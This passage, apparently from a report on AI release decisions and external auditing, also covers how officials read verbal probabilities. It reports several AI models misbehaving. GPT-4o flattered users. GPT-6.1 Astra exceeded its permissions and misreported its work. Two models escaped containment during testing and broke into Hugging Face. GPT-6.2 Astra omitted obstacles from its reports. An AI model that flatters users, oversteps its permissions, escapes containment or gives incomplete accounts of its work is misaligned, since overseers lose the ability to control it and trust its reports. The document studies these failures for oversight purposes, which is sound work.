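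The user trial was a poor safeguard because people often like flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" in the update. The trial also measured immediate reactions, so it was likely to miss the flattery that such feedback had encouraged.

The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and the user trial over the testers' unease. This is easier to see in hindsight, because testers probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and a company that blocked all of them would release very little. A more practical rule would be to delay the release for a week or two while somebody writes a test for the suspected problem. For GPT-4o, a delay would have done little harm, because users already had a working version. Constellation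 Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI decided to test for behavioural problems as it would for any safety risk.

Test results had more influence in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond its permitted work and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

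The decision had a commercial cost. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks, and Jain said it was hard to make an agent persistent without also making it exceed its permissions. The case is therefore good evidence that test results can stop a release, but weaker evidence that they reliably do so, because OpenAI was under unusual pressure. Since July, two of its models had escaped containment during testing and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

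Outsiders also cannot tell how strict OpenAI's standard was, since the news reports give neither scores nor pass marks. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, left known obstacles out of its reports on its work more often than GPT-6 Astra did. That may have been a much milder fault than GPT-6.1 Astra's. If OpenAI published its pass marks before testing, others could check whether it had held both models to the same standard.

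OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reports hearing that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, which Korbak considered part of the job.

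### What outside auditors would need to see

On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore have to choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check.

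To judge whether a company's evidence supports a release, an auditor would need at least:

- the results of every test on the version the company plans to release, since a company that ran 40 tests could otherwise show only the best 10;
- the pass marks, with proof that the company set them before it saw the results;
- full records of test runs that the auditor chooses, including the model's written reasoning, to look for signs that it recognised the test;
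- the company's forecasts for earlier models, and the rates of misbehaviour it measured after releasing them;
- the testers' own notes, and private conversations with them.

An auditor of the GPT-4o update would have found good scores in the test results, but the warning was in the testers' remarks. Staff may hesitate to repeat such remarks to an outsider if they think they could lose their jobs for doing so.

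Giving an auditor access is not enough. The company chooses and pays the auditor, who may therefore be reluctant to criticise it. If the auditor cannot publish its findings or send them to a regulator, only people who already had the evidence will read them.

### How officials read uncertainty

Some of the best evidence that people interpret verbal probabilities differently comes from intelligence work. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for national estimates, recalls that in 1951 his office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a senior official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

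Stating probabilities as numbers rather than words may change what officials decide. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those who received them in words. But when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident.

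More figures do not always help decision-makers. Schwartz and Waters cite research in which highly technical results, presented with little context, left non-specialists less sure what to do. They argue that leaders mostly need the gist. A report can provide both the figures and the gist by giving a range and stating its consequence in familiar terms, such as the number of patients who will wait twelve hours. This suggestion is a reasonable inference from the research, but it does not come from a study of officials deciding whether to field AI.

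### Testing whether evidence changes decisions

Researchers could run that study with systems that other organisations have fielded and whose later performance is known. They would remove the names and randomly give each official either a single score or a six-line report. The official would decide whether to field the system, field it with conditions or refuse it, and the researchers would compare that decision with how the system performed in service. If the longer reports raised the share of good decisions from 50 to 60 per cent, the researchers would need about 390 decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each official made several decisions, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

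Organisations could also track whether evaluations change their decisions. Before each evaluation, the decision-maker would write down what they would do without it and what result would change their mind. If dozens of evaluations never changed a decision, even when the results were bad, the organisation would be paying for tests it ignores.

Researchers would struggle to measure the effect of the Pentagon's cuts by comparing the programmes that DOT&E stopped overseeing with those it kept. The office did not choose them at random, and programmes with less oversight may report fewer faults only because fewer people are looking. Researchers would have to count faults from repair and accident records instead, and it could take years for enough records to accumulate.
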